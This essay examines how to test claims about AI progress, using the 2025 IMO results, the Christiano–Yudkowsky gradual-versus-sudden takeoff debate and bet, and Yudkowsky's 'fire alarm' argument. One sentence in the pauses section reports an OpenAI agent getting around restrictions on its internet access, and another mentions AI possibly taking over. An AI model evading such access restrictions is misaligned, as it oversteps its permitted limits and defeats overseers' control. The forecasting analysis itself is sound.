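A premise about what AI can't do now can become false within months. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. It has six very hard problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold medals. Before the 2025 contest, a trader in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* pointed out that leading language models scored below 5% on the USAMO, a US contest of similar difficulty. That July, experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The trader was right about the scores, but they were a poor guide to how the next models would perform.

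How a model fails is often more informative than its score. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts a judgment, based on the USAMO attempts that spring, that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed, so minor improvements would probably be enough. By May, one of Google's models had solved one of the harder USAMO problems.

Sceptics can defend the missing premise by showing that progress on X is too slow, or by explaining what causes the failure and why more training won't fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan take the second approach when they argue that a fully general system would need extended interaction with the real world. They may be right, but listing more things AI can't do today wouldn't prove it.

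### "Scores are rising fast, so the forecast is right"

The usual version goes like this:

1. Scores on a test are rising fast.
2. At this rate, they will reach a very high level in 2027.
3. So in 2027 AI will be able to do nearly any intellectual work.

The missing premises are that the scores will keep rising at this rate and that a system with such a score could do the work. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that critics doubt both. Recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue, and most of the measurements come from simulated tests. Critics also doubt that better AI research would be enough to produce runaway progress. In the same article, Cotra says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, a conclusion that depends on simply extending the trend.

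Trends can also turn out faster than forecasters assume. Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast of 2020 had a largely sound method but a date that now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because she underestimated progress in algorithms, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

By themselves, rising scores refute only a forecast that they would stall.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

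One fair success proves that a system has an ability, but a failure proves only that the ability didn't appear despite the testers' elicitation, meaning their efforts to get the system's best performance.

After the 2025 IMO, the testing project MathArena gave the problems to models that were already public. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem and got partial credit on two others, even though MathArena had it generate 32 solutions at a time and select the best. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then reported a gold-medal result from the same model, using careful prompts and repeated checking. Epoch AI cautions that nobody had independently verified this claim when it first appeared. If the result holds up, even a serious test like MathArena's would have led people to underestimate the model.

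Failures become convincing evidence that a model lacks an ability when many people try hard to elicit it in different ways. If a capable model would show the ability in half of all serious attempts, it would fail ten independent attempts in a row only about once in 1,000 times. Ten attempts with similar prompts aren't independent, so their failure is weaker evidence.

A success proves something only if it was achieved fairly. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students' and gave them 35 points out of 42. They confirmed that the proofs were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints, so the result proves what the system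 could do with that preparation. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even if the proof is correct, we can't tell from this claim who had the important ideas.

A success may also show that the task was easier than people thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) that people often misjudge how much intelligence a task requires, and that the impressive tasks AI does first will tend to be those whose requirements they most overestimated. He thinks Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion mostly showed that a computer can play chess without methods that are useful for much else. He took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because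 its methods were more general.

### Two theories that fit the same evidence

Two people can disagree sharply about where AI is heading and still expect the same things for years. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) spent an evening in an online chat looking for a prediction they disagreed on.

Christiano expected gradual change. He thought the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, because slightly weaker but already very useful AI would come before any extremely powerful AI. Yudkowsky expected sudden change. He thought AI that improves itself could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear pile, where raising the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

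Christiano wanted to measure AI's power by its economic value, since an AI that suddenly became powerful should suddenly become valuable. But Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow institutions would keep even very capable AI from having much economic effect. Both therefore expected the economy to look fairly normal for a while, and Christiano concluded that their disagreement didn't lead to "many prediction differences in advance".

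Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano suggested that its revenue might double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Nearly any result would have fit his view, so hardly any could have supported it. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky couldn't claim later events had proved him right without first saying what he expected.

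Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about past progress. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra, they went over the history of Go programs. Christiano calculated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in roughly five. After adjustments, his best guess was that AlphaZero had arrived about ten years early. Yudkowsky considered Go a good example of a sudden jump. Christiano thought a large company had put far more effort into a game that few people had worked on, and that this wouldn't happen in a crowded industry.

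Christiano ruled out AI going from below human level to far above it in two hours and thought a rise over two years was likely. Yudkowsky thought either was possible. A two-hour jump would refute Christiano's view, but a two-year rise would be only mild evidence against Yudkowsky's. Nobody would see either outcome until very late.

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled seems closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's. Christiano had predicted that AI would eventually make the whole field advance twice as fast, and that the next doubling might take only six months. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could even measure the speed of AI progress. But METR studied only one company, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Yudkowsky had also said that people would always be able to find a precursor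 afterwards, however sudden the final step was. Gradual progress can also be fast, and Christiano now thinks AI could take over within a year.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast they disagreed about, and Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule based on the problems' positions and subjects.

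Christiano used logarithms to decide how much credit each forecaster could earn. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, because he had given that result a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. If it didn't, Christiano would get log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a one-bit gain. But Christiano thought it would also be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

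The 2025 result settled the bet in Yudkowsky's favour, and according to a later comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed it. Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five of the six problems. Neither solved problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance didn't happen that year.

The win depended partly on luck. An IMO usually has two hard problems, but Epoch AI points out that this contest had only one, which was exceptionally hard. The other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. If the contest had included the usual two hard problems and the models had failed both, they would have scored 28 points, the same score that earned Google's system a silver medal in 2024.

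A gold medal could also have come from much narrower technology. A commenter who had been a contest juror warned Christiano in 2022 that a program with special solvers for geometry and equations might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving the last one. The models that scored 35 in 2025 also missed the last problem, but they were language models working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. A year earlier, Google's system had needed two to three days of computing and experts to translate the problems. For forecasting general AI, this change in how the systems worked is more informative than the medal.

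Christiano had written in advance that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, though by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He also wrote that few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was no trend to extend. A surprise there would therefore be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment, which was the main thing he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. After the result, one reader admitted to having lost track of the theories behind the bet.

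### Unreleased models, slow adoption and pauses

A failure can mislead because the strongest model isn't public. When OpenAI announced its IMO result, one of its researchers wrote that people at leading AI companies usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even many of his colleagues had not expected this result. An outsider who tested every public model the week before might reasonably have concluded that no AI could win gold. A forecast should therefore specify whether a model must exist or be on sale by the deadline, and allow a few months afterwards for evidence about internal models to come out.

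Low use can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky gave the example of vaccines, which scientists can design in a day but which take years to get approved, so a faster design tool would change little, however good it was. But he also said that a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is almost worthless economically, and there the cause of low use is that the technology isn't good enough. These two causes are easiest to tell apart in an industry with few legal barriers, such as software. When software developers adopt AI freely and still release only 1.3 times as many products, regulation can't be the explanation. Either the tools can't yet do the rest of the work, or people haven't tried using them for it.

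A deliberate pause can make a forecast impossible to score. If a substantial slowdown happens and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, for example, Lifland and colleagues' conditional forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

OpenAI has already paused work on its models more than once. In August 2026 it said it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its products were delayed only briefly.

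These pauses are too short to excuse a large miss. A company that stops for two weeks might reach a milestone a month late, but hardly a year late, and its competitors can keep going. The forecast for 2027 would still count under the three-month limit suggested earlier.

Forecasters can also give a probability for each case. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Their overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Readers can then score that forecast whether or not a slowdown happens.

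### Whether early signs can work as a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is the best-known argument that no test result will settle these disputes in time. He begins with an experiment in which smoke filled a room while groups of three students completed a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, whereas students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. He argues that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that artificial general intelligence will have no such alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the signs.

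So far he has mostly been right about this. An IMO gold medal might have served as an alarm, but within three weeks Epoch AI gave good reasons why it meant little. METR's report on Anthropic alarmed several forecasters, but critics replied that too much of the evidence was missing.

He also expected hardly anyone to feel free to say such AI was near until shortly before it arrived. Prominent researchers now say so openly. That fits his prediction if it arrives in the next year or two, but if it takes another 15 years, they will have spoken up much earlier than he expected.

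Early signs can still be useful without universal agreement. They can refute claims that specify a date and change probabilities, and a company can commit in advance to acting on them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for faster research. Without waiting for an alarm, people can also follow Mowshowitz's advice to prepare for decisive events in 2027 while avoiding plans that would fail if those events came later.

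The essay also gives a good way to turn a vague opinion into a test. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts who thought general AI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method had reached about 70%. People who expect very fast progress should answer the opposite question and name the most modest thing they are very confident AI will do within two years.

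### What would count against each kind of claim

| Claim | Observation that would count strongly against it |
|---|---|
| AI can do X now | Several outside teams try hard, with the developer's best tools, and can't get it to do X on new examples |
| No AI can do X now | One success on a new example, with independent checks and no human help |
| AI will be able to do X by a certain date | The date passes and the best public and internal systems still fail after serious attempts |
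| AI of this kind will never do X | A system of this kind does X |
| Scores will keep rising at the present rate | Several new models in a row fall well below the trend on a test that still has room at the top |
| Higher scores mean more useful work | Scores keep rising while success on a fixed sample of real tasks stays flat |
| Progress will be gradual | AI goes from giving researchers little help to doing nearly all their work within a few weeks |
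| Progress will be sudden | AI takes over research step by step for years, and the pace rises smoothly until people are no longer needed |
| AI will spread slowly through the economy | Within two years, most employers in several heavily regulated industries give AI work that people used to do |
| AI will reach a milestone by a certain date unless companies pause | The date passes without the milestone, and no pause was long enough to meet the condition |
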